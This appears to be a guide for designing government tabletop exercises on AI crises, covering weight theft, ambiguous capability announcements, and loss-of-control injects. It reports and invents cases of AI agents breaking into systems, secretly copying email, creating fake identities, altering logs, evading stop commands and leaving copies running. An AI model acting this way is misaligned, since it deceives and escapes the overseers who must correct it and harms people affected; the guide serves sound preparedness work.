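*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 story, compares how much data thieves must move to steal model weights and research ideas. Stealing weights means moving about two terabytes a month, whereas a kilobyte, roughly a long paragraph of text, can hold a useful share of a month's best research ideas. Dean calls this a millionfold difference, but his figures imply a factor of about two billion. Even two terabytes a month is only 0.8 megabytes a second, which many home internet connections could handle.

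If the thief is after the weights, ministers can ask the developer to restrict the fast connections out of its data centres, but this doesn't protect the methods. Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees of a leading company know enough to reproduce important ideas from memory, and thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal some of them. After a theft of methods, ministers would have to decide how far to investigate the staff, and would worry more about the rival's next model than its current one.

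Who stole the model affects what happens to the copy. An intelligence service would probably keep it secret and use it for research, whereas criminals might rent it out or use it to attack banks. In a loss-of-control exercise, the model itself may be a suspect. The staff should also decide how confident the investigators are and give the players a percentage, because one minister may take "moderate confidence" to mean 55% and another 80%. Either figure would justify asking hosting companies to look for the copy, but few governments would want to impose sanctions on a nuclear power at 55%.

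The date of the theft determines whether the ministers can still prevent it. If the thief has copied only 60% of the file, they can have the connection cut, and the partial copy is probably useless. But the thief will then know that someone is watching, and the investigators may lose their best chance of identifying the thief. If the transfer finished yesterday, the ministers can only try to find the copy. If it finished two months ago, they have to assume that there are several copies and that the thief has removed the safeguards.

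Finally, a thief needs chips, electricity and engineers to run the model. A gang with a few rented servers could run enough copies to commit fraud but not enough to do serious AI research. The ministers can act through hosting companies, which can refuse to rent to the gang, but this wouldn't stop a state with its own data centres.

### The theft in AI 2027

AI 2027, which some organisers use as a starting point, shows how much detail a convincing theft scenario needs. In this story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, China is about six months behind the leading American company, and its intelligence agencies plan to steal that company's model. The agencies think they can succeed with the help of spies, but perhaps only once, because the company will notice and tighten its security. They must either take the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk being unable to get in later.

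In AI 2027, China holds off on stealing Agent-1 and takes the weights of the more capable Agent-2 in early 2027. Agent-1 would have sped up Chinese research by nearly half, while Agent-2 can triple the American company's rate of progress on algorithms. Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes to the story say that 200 researchers and 50 government officials work inside the secret part of the American project. Several of them are spies, often coerced by China through relatives at home. Dean expects the US government to learn of the theft within a month and to respond partly by helping the company with security.

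In the story, China also has the computing power to run the stolen model, Agent-2. It has assembled the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100 chips, a 2024 standard, at one site with two gigawatts of power. That is half of what the American company has, and the chips are of mixed types that work together poorly. Engineers use Agent-2 to work on this problem, and within about a month China is using its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs.

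The American response is also a compromise, because closing every fast connection would make the next theft much harder, but the data centres that train the model have to exchange huge files quickly. The company closes most external links and keeps the ones it needs for training, with more monitoring and encryption. For the next model, Agent-3, it closes more of them, so a similar theft would take over three months. The Agent-3 file is about ten terabytes, which implies that a thief could transfer out no more than about 1.3 megabytes a second.

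An organiser could turn this into a good inject because nearly every detail leads to a decision. Ministers could debate how much training to give up for better security, or whether to tell the public. But if players get the whole account at once, they have nothing left to find out, and the discussion will probably turn quickly to retaliation. It would be better to tell them in the first turn that the weights have been stolen, and let them ask who took them and whether the thief has the chips.

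Organisers should also be careful not to treat the theft as an independently confirmed forecast. AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* includes much the same event, in which China steals Agent-2 with the help of spies in each of the leading American companies. But it comes from the same group and reuses the same fictional companies, so it adds little independent support.

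### A weak and a strong theft inject

Here is a weak version of a theft inject for the cabinet exercise.

> Intelligence shows that the rival has stolen our most advanced AI. How do you respond?

A stronger version might read like this.

> **From the national cybersecurity agency, Tuesday, 9:10** Between the 2nd and the 19th of last month, someone copied the complete weights of the developer's newest model to a server abroad. We have found no sign that they also took research code, but we have checked only two of the developer's five offices. The method resembles earlier operations by the rival's intelligence service, and we think there is about a 60% chance that it was responsible. The main alternative is a criminal group, which would have to rent specialised chips, whereas the intelligence service has its own data centres. The developer wants to warn every large hosting company at noon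 so they can search for the model. Whoever has the model will probably hear about the warning. Should the developer go ahead?

From the weak version, the ministers learn only who committed the theft. "Our most advanced AI" could mean a file, a set of ideas or both. The ministers have no specific decision to make and no deadline, so they may well spend twenty minutes debating whether a theft is an act of war.

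In the stronger version, the ministers' answer depends on who has the model, which they don't know. If criminals have it, the warning might help a hosting company find it that afternoon. If the intelligence service has it, the search will find nothing, and the service will learn that its operation is no longer secret. Ministers could reasonably choose either course at 60%. The gap in the search for stolen research code also rewards a player who asks about the other three offices.

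The thief's identity is part of the ground truth, so the staff have to settle it before play and keep to it whatever the ministers decide.

### Whether an announcement is a claim or a fact

A capability announcement requires less investigation than a theft, but the staff have to decide whether it is true and whether the players can tell. If the exercise is meant to practise governing a country that has AGI, the briefing should present the achievement as a verified fact, or the group may spend its two hours doubting it. If the aim is to see how officials would judge a company's claim, the staff should give them little information beyond the claim itself.

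*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a RAND scenario. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because it has passed a performance threshold that it claims amounts to AGI.

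Girven describes the first turn slightly differently, as an announcement by China. The difference matters when writing a similar inject. A public announcement may be a bluff, and allies and financial markets react to it at the same time as the players. With a secret report, players have to judge how reliable the source is and whether they can act without exposing it.

The players had to judge both the American company's claim and the one implied by China's deadline. They wanted the government to understand advanced AI at home and abroad, to be able to work out quickly whether the first country with AGI would keep its advantage, and to have an established way of working with AI companies. Many of their practical recommendations would speed up American AI development. They often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they considered giving companies access to sensitive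 or even classified data.

The players' disagreements are more informative than their demand for technical judgement, which the script almost guaranteed, as with attribution in Robot Insurgency. Players who thought AGI would give its first owner a decisive advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if that meant bypassing normal government procedures. How much time they thought they had depended partly on how they defined AGI. Those who worried more about losing to China than about the dangers of the technology wanted to speed up American work or obstruct Chinese work, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

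An organiser could reduce the argument over definitions by stating what the system can do instead of calling it AGI, but this would hide a real problem, because companies use the term and officials disagree about what it means. One compromise is to let the company say "AGI" in its announcement and have an expert ready with a list of what the system has done.

The order of the two turns may matter too. Players hear about a huge Chinese programme before the American company asks for help, which makes the request look more urgent. If they heard from the company first, they might treat the request as an ordinary appeal for public money. RAND could test this by reversing the turns in a few runs.

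#### Cyber Surprise and the European exercises

Cyber Surprise, another scenario Girven names, starts with a Chinese cyberattack AI that outclasses American defences. RAND has also run it six times. Players need to argue less about definitions than they do with AGI, because they can picture what happens if an attacker gets into a power grid. The premise also leads more directly to action, since a country can protect its hospitals and banks without settling exactly how good the Chinese system is.

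The premise has become less speculative. According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, most assessments suggest that China already has AI models with remarkable cyber capabilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. An organiser who uses the scenario now has to tell players whether the Chinese system is better than the American models they have read about or only as good. Otherwise half the group may assume that American defenders can use an equally strong AI. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends giving the US government more AI expertise and better access to AI, along with more resilient infrastructure. The first two would help officials check a report of such a Chinese system, and the last would be useful even if the report were wrong.

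A company can also make its claim easy to check by releasing the model. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the first turn, criminals use a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government has to rely on the developer's account of the risks. In the second, a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and can be downloaded by anyone.

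Government experts could test the second model without permission, but so could any criminal. The officials also lost the influence they had over FlowGPT's developer. The exercise therefore gave them good reason to want independent testing and a plan for models that nobody can recall. They also spent time arguing about whether the attacks were a national crisis, and afterwards wanted to agree on thresholds in advance.

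### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

A real announcement from September 2026 could serve as a model for an inject about a capability announcement. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra also scored 62.7% that day, and the near-perfect score was achieved with a custom adapter (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

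Both figures are correct. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation behind the test ran Astra in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what it can remember between steps. In the standard harness, used for every company's model, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other, it could use OpenAI's features for keeping its hidden reasoning and condensing long sessions. The run with OpenAI's features scored higher and cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run.

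OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates" the test, meaning that the test has almost nothing left to measure. According to a footnote, OpenAI's set-up changes two settings to match real use better. ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It had said at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have a narrow format and fixed rules, unlike the real world.

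TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how the higher figure spread. News coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, which had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and the earlier 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement. TNW also cites *Fortune*'s finding that OpenAI changed five figures in its post after publication. OpenAI changed one error rate from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%.

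Exercise staff can follow this episode and write two accurate figures that seem to conflict, so that an announcement is ambiguous without anyone lying. Which figure matters depends on the decision. A minister who wants to compare companies needs the score from the standard harness. But if she is worried about what criminals could do with the model, she should pay more attention to the higher score, because criminals will use whatever set-up works best.

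### A weak and a strong announcement inject

A weak version takes one line.

> The developer has achieved AGI.

The strong version borrows the two test set-ups from September and the request for help from Two Moonshots.

At 8:00 on Tuesday, the developer issues a press release: "Our new model completed 19 of 20 month-long engineering projects without human help. By our definition, this is artificial general intelligence. We are asking the government for priority access to two gigawatts of electricity, and we need an answer by Friday to keep our lead." At 8:40, the national AI testing institute sends a note: "Last week we gave the same model the same 20 projects, and it completed 11. The company used its own software to manage the model's memory, and we used the software we use for every model. Repeating the test with the company's software would take ten days."

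With the weak version, players have to take the staff's word for something real experts could not agree on, and each will imagine a different system. With the strong version, they learn what the system did, who tested it, and what the company wants. The company has an obvious reason to exaggerate, but the ministers can't assume it did, because the institute explains the gap in its note without accusing anyone.

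The second test can't finish before the deadline, so ministers who want to wait for its result would have to refuse the request or ask for more time. They could also grant some of the electricity now and make the rest depend on the result. A good group may notice that the model is worth stealing even if it can finish only 11 of these projects, so they could ask on Tuesday how well the developer protects it, without knowing which figure is right.

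### Naming real countries and companies

Using the names of real countries saves much explanation. If the rival is China, a trade official already knows about the limits on its access to advanced chips, and a diplomat knows whom to contact. With an invented country, players would need pages of briefing before they could judge whether it could run a stolen model.

The disadvantage is that players also bring their opinions, as they did in CIGI's workshop when the superintelligence had a Chinese owner. If a theft inject mentions China, many players will treat the attribution as settled, no matter how confident the investigators say they are. The scenario then can't show how the group handles doubt, which was the most useful part of Robot Insurgency.

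Organisers can name China as the rival in the starting conditions and leave the thief unnamed in the inject. Players will still suspect China, as real officials would, but they will have to defend that suspicion. To test how much the name matters, organisers could give two similar groups the same evidence but a different suspect, such as China or Russia. If one group is much more certain than the other, the evidence can't explain the difference. CSIS's *Red Kraken* proposes a related method, in which trained AI agents try out alternative Chinese, Russian and Iranian campaigns to expose planners' assumptions.

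Companies are easier to disguise, because what a company can do usually matters more to players than its name. Kokotajlo and colleagues use the real United States and China but invent the companies OpenBrain and DeepCent, to avoid singling out a real one. Two Moonshots refers only to an unnamed leading American company. In the European exercises, the government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure. Officials could probably discuss that more freely if the company was invented than if it was a real one whose executives they knew.

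An invented name has a drawback when the company's conduct matters to the exercise. Players who read that OpenAI or Anthropic has reported a theft can draw on what that company has promised about security and how it behaved in earlier incidents. For "OpenBrain", the exercise staff have to invent that record, and they may make the company more careless or more cooperative than any real one. A real name is the better choice when the company is taking part and wants to rehearse its response. In a government exercise whose papers might leak, a real name could start a rumour that officials think that company's model has been stolen.

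## Injects about a detected escape attempt and a warning-shot incident

When a developer detects an escape attempt, or an incident serves as a warning shot, the AI system itself appears to have acted. Ministers often can't tell at first whether it pursued its own aim, made a mistake or followed somebody's instructions, and they may have to decide how to respond before anyone knows which.

An escape attempt is a move by an AI system to run or act outside the computers and permissions that its operators gave it. Players have to decide how to contain it, including whether to cut a connection that hospitals also use. A warning shot may be over by the time players hear of it, so they have to judge whether a small amount of harm points to a much greater danger, and how much disruption that danger would justify. One incident can be both. If the developer in the cabinet exercise stops a suspicious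 upload halfway, the ministers have a containment problem until they know that nothing else got out, and a warning shot after that.

### Six facts to settle before writing

The staff should settle six facts for either kind of inject, listed here with invented entries. The warning shot borrows from a story by AI Futures, in which a hospital network has an AI system update the software in its medication dispensers. The AI removes a rarely used safety check to make the software faster, and weeks later four intensive-care patients die.

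| Fact | Escape attempt | Warning shot |
|---|---|---|
| What someone observed | The model's account sent a large file to a server that the developer doesn't rent. | Four patients received overdoses after the model rewrote a hospital's dispensing software. |
| Who observed it | One engineer on the developer's night shift | A hospital pharmacist, then a coroner |
| Innocent explanations | A backup went to the wrong address, or an employee used the model's account. | The model made a programming error that a person might have made. |
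| Whether it continues | The transfer stopped at 5:40. Nobody has looked for others. | This hospital has removed the software. Thirty others still use it. |
| Harm so far | None known | Four deaths |
| Who else knows | The developer's chief executive and the owner of the server | The families and one journalist, who don't know that an AI wrote the code |

It is better for the staff to report the file transfer and let the engineer offer an opinion about it, because writing that the model "tried to escape" draws the conclusion for the ministers. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts or sent an email. OpenAI thought the behaviour might come from training its models to resist prompt injection, but said it was uncertain. An organiser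 could give ministers this report almost unchanged, because nobody has suffered any harm and the company can't fully explain what its system did.

How far ministers can trust the report depends on who observed the incident. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a 2026 opinion article about military systems, argues that a model's account cannot establish that its behaviour was authorised or that an attempt to stop it worked. Operators need records that the AI cannot alter. The staff should therefore know whether the night-shift engineer was reading a log that the model could edit, even if they tell only players who ask.

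Innocent explanations are easy to find in the incidents of 2026. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents from tests in which its models had internet access by mistake. In one, the Hindustan Times reports, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. To the business, this would have looked like a deliberate attack. An AI's unauthorised actions can also be mistaken for a human crime. In December 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model noticed that agents had attempted to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation. A security team that finds mining software on its computers would normally suspect a human thief.

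Each innocent explanation should also imply something players can check. If the large file was a misdirected backup, the same transfer probably took place last week, so the staff should have an answer ready if a minister asks whether it did.

The Eurasia Review article distinguishes three conditions relevant to whether the activity continues. A boundary violation means a system exceeded its authority. In a failure of operational control, people could not contain the system in time. Control is unverified when the evidence is missing or unreliable. Unverified control probably makes the best inject for a cabinet, because ministers have to decide who carries the burden of proof. The article places that burden on the operators and recommends reducing the AI's permissions until they can show they are in control. Eleven hospitals rely on the model, so reducing its permissions would disrupt their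 work, and some ministers will refuse to do it on the word of one engineer.

The article's example would work well as a follow-up. An operator orders an AI to stop redirecting military shipments, and the screen confirms the order, but a second agent, working for the first, keeps making changes through another service. In the cabinet exercise, the developer could report in good faith that it has stopped the model, when it has stopped only the part it can see.

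The line of the inject about who else knows of the incident often sets the players' deadline. If a journalist plans to publish in the morning, the ministers have one evening to respond. The AI companies' private "day after" planning focuses on public anger, which suggests that this line deserves as much care as the technical ones.

### How long people took to find out in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity exam broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A second case concerns access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

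| Case | Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | The attack took place. | 0–2 |
| | 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed it. | 5 |
| | 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside the company. | 8 |
| | 20 July | OpenAI identified its agents as the likely cause. | 9 |
| | 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports. | 46 |
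| Medicare | 18 June | The access took place. | 0 |
| | August | OpenAI became aware of it. | 44–74 |
| | 10 September | The Australian government learned of it. | 84 |

The *Hindustan Times* gives the dates of the Hugging Face attack and of OpenAI's detection. The other dates for the case come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and *Fortune*'s coverage of the August reports.

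Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious on its own side. A scriptwriter might well have had the developer raise the alarm instead, as in the cabinet scene. A likely cause was identified nine days after the first intrusion. This is close to the timing in Robot Insurgency, where Smith and colleagues put one game week between the attack and the news that AI agents were behind it. They published their report on that scenario in October 2025, about nine months before the Hugging Face attack, so this part of the script has held up well.

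In the Medicare case, OpenAI became aware of the access after 44 to 74 days, and the government learned of it 10 to 40 days later. An inject with this timing would probably reach ministers too late for containment. They could still decide how quickly a developer must report such an incident, and whether to ask every other developer to search its records for the past three months.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, detected unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity evaluation on 28 July. It stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review. Agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to win approval, but a human maintainer refused it. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access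 and found no real-world harm from the incident. No cabinet could have met in time to affect the outcome, so organisers who use this timing should write the inject as a warning shot and leave containment to staff on site.

### The Hugging Face case as an event list

An organiser can turn the five Hugging Face dates into an event list for a two-hour exercise. The version below keeps the real intervals and the order in which the facts came out, but the software library and cabinet are invented and the developer is unnamed. Day 1 corresponds to 11 July.

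| Game day | Time in session | What the players learn | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Before play | Nothing. The staff record as ground truth that the developer's AI agents are breaking into the library. | Nothing |
| 6 | 0:05 | The library announces that intruders got into its main systems for about two and a half days. It names no culprit. | Should hospitals and banks stop using software from the library? |
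| 9 | 0:30 | The developer tells the technology minister in confidence that it has found suspicious activity on its own computers. It sees no proven link to the library. | Should the minister tell the library, or keep the confidence? |
| 10 | 0:50 | The developer now thinks that its own AI agents carried out the attack. It is isolating them and can't yet say that it has found them all. | Should the government order the developer to shut down more than it has offered to? Who tells the public? |
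| 47 | 1:35 | The developer and outside researchers publish reports. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The reports describe the agents' motives differently. | What should change, and which earlier decisions would the ministers now reverse? |

The figures in the last row are real and come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026).

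The break-in announced on day 6 looks ordinary, so real ministers would have little reason to suspect an AI, but players who accepted an invitation to an AI loss-of-control exercise will suspect one immediately. The organisers can invite them to a "cyber crisis" exercise instead, or include a criminal group with a good motive, but they probably can't fully recreate the surprise.

The list also makes things easy for the government, because the developer tells a minister what it knows on the same day. Given the Medicare case, an organiser might reasonably hold back the day 9 and day 10 injects, or give them only to a player acting as the developer's chief executive and see whether that player contacts the government.

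As written, all five events are scripted, but the ground truth makes it easy for the staff to reward a good move. If the ministers respond to the library's announcement by asking every AI developer to check its own systems, the staff can bring the day 9 inject forward, because the agents have been active on the developer's computers since day 1.

### Too mild to notice or too severe to manage

Players dismiss an incident if it looks like the many others that came to nothing. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. The previous peak was 10.5 a day in March. The latest rate is about 340 a month, so a minister needs a reason to spend an afternoon on any one of them. Mariami Tkeshelashvili says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) about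 its research on warning shots that people often dismiss such behaviour in working systems as "glitches".

At the other extreme, the post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game whose players largely agreed at the end that it was too late to stop the rogue superintelligence, which they thought would outmanoeuvre everyone else, perhaps by a method nobody had imagined. A game can end this way, but an opening inject that put the ministers in the same position would leave them with nothing useful to do in the two hours of play.

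Organisers can use published warning signs to aim between the two. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of an approaching attack. They list seven signs:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal while appearing obedient
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the system's operators
- deception
- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement
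- acquiring resources without authorisation
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation
- gradual drift away from the behaviour the developers intended

They also propose warning levels. Level 0 is normal operation. The table pairs the other levels with invented injects for the cabinet exercise.

| Level | What people have seen | An inject at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signs in research or controlled tests only | In a test last week, the model hid a failed task from its examiners in 3 of 200 attempts. |
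| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same sign | One hospital's copy of the model altered a log after making an error. |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern | Five hospitals and a bank have found altered logs. |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm | Thirty organisations have found altered logs and accounts that nobody authorised. Two patients have died. |
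| 5 | Failed control mechanisms, ineffective corrections and large-scale harm, with few ways to contain it | The developer has shut the model down twice. Copies are still running in forty countries, and payments have stopped in six. |

In the Institute for Security and Technology interview, Ritika Verma distinguishes Level 3, where people can still reverse the situation, from Level 4, where they may start to lose that ability. The boundary between the two is a good place to set a cabinet exercise, because the ministers still have useful options but can't be sure how long they will last.

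Real incidents don't always fit one level. The Hugging Face attack began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but it compromised another company's working systems, and measurable harm belongs to Level 4. Ministers could spend half an hour debating the level, much as the officials in the exercises by Shamir and colleagues argued over whether they faced a national crisis. Organisers who don't want to test how ministers classify an incident can have the cybersecurity agency announce a level in the inject.

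Exercise designers can also set the severity of an incident by first choosing the decision that the ministers should face. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) matches three classes of incident to the measures each would justify. For an AI actively working against its operators, Class 0 calls for closer monitoring and isolating particular machines. Class 1 calls for shutting down parts of the network, denying the AI computing power and coordinating with other countries. In Class 2, governments cut off power and other critical infrastructure and accept catastrophic damage, because the alternative could be the end of humanity.

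For the ministers, an organiser should usually aim for Class 1, because a developer can take most of the Class 0 measures without a cabinet, and few groups could discuss the Class 2 measures sensibly in two hours without preparation. Gruetzemacher also excludes from response planning any case in which regaining control is impossible, since governments can only try to prevent such cases. Organisers can leave them out of injects too.

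Even his lowest class is more severe than most events of 2026, because he counts an incident as loss of control only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An exercise can therefore begin with an event like the Hugging Face attack and become a Class 1 incident if the ministers miss the remaining copies.

#### Raising the danger without raising the harm

If players might dismiss a warning shot, the staff can make the incident more alarming by changing what it reveals about the AI. Increasing the number of deaths often makes the inject worse, because the discussion then turns to emergency services and compensation. In the story by AI Futures, researchers at the company go through the AI's logs and conclude that it knew overdoses were possible and went ahead. The death toll is still four, but this finding is more alarming than a programming error, which a hospital can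 fix, because an AI that knowingly accepts a risk to patients may do the same in every other hospital that uses it.

The staff can also vary how many copies are involved. One faulty copy is a problem for one hospital, but the post about a single rogue AI also mentions a scenario in which all copies of a model go rogue together. If two unconnected hospitals report the same behaviour on the same morning, players will see the difference without the staff adding more deaths.

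Harm can also be serious without being physical. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a conference in November that loss-of-control events could easily occur in financial markets. The Hindustan Times, which reported his remarks, also reported that several US banks are restricting what their AI agents can access and reviewing how to stop them. An inject in which a bank can't stop its trading agent would require a finance minister to make a major decision before anyone has died.

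### RAND's five loss-of-control scenarios

RAND's synthesis of 26 loss-of-control games covers a wider range of crises than these two injects. Its five scenarios are Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, Business and Civil Society, and two about energy, one set in Europe and the other on the Korean Peninsula. In all of them, AGI advances faster than governments can regulate it, and players must develop immediate and longer-term responses. The researchers collected the issues that players raised and the capabilities and ready-made plans that players wanted for a period in which "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse".

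Remote Control sounds closest to an escape, but RAND's summary gives only its name, which is weak evidence about the plot. Cyber Surprise is about something else, a Chinese cyberattack AI that could be causing a crisis for the United States while fully obeying its operators.

Combining such different scenarios helps show whether a request depends on the wording of one briefing. If players ask for the same capability in a Korean energy crisis and after a cyberattack, it probably doesn't. However, readers can learn little about any particular inject from the combined findings. The 26 games covered five scenarios, an average of about five games each, so an organiser who wants to know how ministers react to a detected escape would need to see those games separately.

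### Whether to tell players that the AI is misaligned

Published designs differ on how much players should learn about the AI's aims. In Robot Insurgency, nobody finds out what the agents want. In the overdose story, researchers read the AI's reasoning and firmly conclude that it is misaligned. Players told only about the four deaths would not know whether the AI was misaligned.

The best reason to tell players which kind of loss of control they face is that the right response depends on it. Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to oversee, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people can reset quickly, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Against an adversarial AI, governments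 need measures that they can escalate and keep in place until they have removed the threat, because the AI may otherwise leave dormant copies on other devices and return when the restrictions end. Ministers therefore need to know which case they face to decide sensibly when to reconnect the hospitals.

Some players may also not consider misalignment unless someone mentions it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that AI researchers in their working group thought policymakers knew little about loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises to test this and found a gap in knowledge about the consequences. A minister who has never heard of an AI deceiving its developer will probably treat the file transfer as a fault in the backup system and move on.

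One reason to leave the agents' motive open is that real investigators have not had a firm answer. Six weeks after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called its agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers. Russell says they went to steal information so that they would do well. These accounts overlap, but they would lead a minister to different opinions of the agents, and all of them came after the urgent decisions. If the staff give a firm answer on day 10, they remove a difficulty that a real cabinet would almost certainly have.

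Stix and colleagues argue that ordinary malfunctions could still cause a loss of control even if researchers solved alignment. The test proposed in Eurasia Review is whether people can stop the system in time, which doesn't require proof that the system meant to defy anyone. If the ministers can't stop the copying, they need to act whether the cause is a hidden aim or a coding error.

However, players may interpret ambiguous evidence to fit the opinions they already hold. One minister might see a software fault and another a plot, and neither would change their mind. The staff can reduce this problem by releasing evidence that favors one explanation, such as a log entry showing that the model's account was used to check whether anyone was watching before the file was sent. That is harder to explain as a misdirected backup, but an employee using the account might have done the same.

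For most cabinet exercises, leaving the question open seems better, as long as the staff have settled the answer themselves and give players evidence when they ask for it. Many of the urgent steps, such as preserving the logs, searching for other copies and keeping the hospitals running without the model, make sense under either explanation. But if the exercise is meant to practise a later decision, such as whether to lift restrictions on an AI that has already tried to get around them, the briefing should tell players that the AI is misaligned. They can't practise that decision if half of them think they are dealing with a faulty backup.

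## What carries over from emergency exercises to AI crises

Organisers have borrowed most of their methods for writing injects from people who prepare for floods, chemical spills and cyberattacks. In RAND's 2025 report on preparing for loss of control, Somani and colleagues also follow the pattern of an emergency service, dividing their recommendations into detection, escalation and containment. They want AI developers to set out how a warning reaches the people who can act on it, and to practise this regularly. They also want governments to consider requiring incident reports.

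But they find that much of what an emergency planner normally starts from is missing. Governments and developers have no common framework for analysing loss of control, and nobody has set a clear threshold for when an incident becomes an emergency. Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

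Planners of emergency exercises usually make four assumptions that aren't safe to make in an AI crisis: that the players have a plan, that the planners know the right response, that the hazard doesn't react to the responders, and that everyone knows who is in charge.

### A plan to test

California, New York and the European Union require developers to report AI incidents, but according to The Future Society's *AI Security Policy*, the US has no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. China has gone further. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025. Organisers in Beijing therefore have a document to test, although a guide for AI services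 may be of little use when a model is copying itself abroad.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention, such as testing a model's capabilities, and neglect how companies and governments would coordinate if prevention failed. It proposes that companies and governments exchange their if-then rules in advance, including how each would get from a warning sign to a decision.

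An exercise can produce such rules as well as test them. In the cabinet exercise, the ministers could spend the first half hour writing one, such as "If the developer finds a copy of its model on someone else's servers, the technology minister asks the host to isolate them within an hour." Later injects then test the rule. The first report might come from the hosting company instead of the developer, and the technology minister might be on a plane. By the end, the ministers have a draft plan and know two ways it could fail.

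Without a plan to work back from, the staff also need another source of events. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests the "loss scenarios" produced by system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), an engineering method for finding how the controls on a system could fail. These scenarios describe how such failures lead to harm. If AI companies shared them with governments, officials could use them in response plans and tabletop exercises. For instance, a developer might discover that its shutdown command stops a model but that another program automatically restarts it. An inject based on this fault would be more convincing than most that scriptwriters could invent, and the developer could fix the fault afterwards.

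### A known right response

Players can surprise planners who think they know the right response. Riecker describes a televised exercise in which the warship USS Freedom faced several remote-controlled attack boats. The planners wanted to test the ship's guns, but the captain disabled the boats with the ship's wake and never fired, which upset the lead controller. Riecker thinks somebody had failed to explain or understand the rules, and recommends a good briefing for players before they start.

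Organisers who want ministers to try out a particular emergency power can follow this advice and state that aim in the briefing. The advice doesn't help them decide what a cabinet should do about an escaped AI model. Somani and colleagues found no clear consensus even on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control, or on the best warning signs.

The staff can still separate the steps that have a known answer from those that don't. Ministers should preserve the logs, warn the hospitals before a shutdown and record who decided what, and an evaluator can tick these off as in any emergency exercise. Whether to shut down has no known answer, so the evaluator should instead record which options the ministers considered, what information they asked for, and what would have changed their minds. For an inject that calls for such a decision, the staff also need to prepare consequences for more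 than one answer.

Accidental loss of control is closer to an ordinary emergency, because engineers can prepare for it by installing the circuit breakers that Gruetzemacher recommends. Suppose that hundreds of AI purchasing agents from different companies start bidding against each other for electricity, faster than anyone can follow. The right response is probably to disconnect them, and organisers can time how long the players take to do it.

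### A hazard that doesn't react

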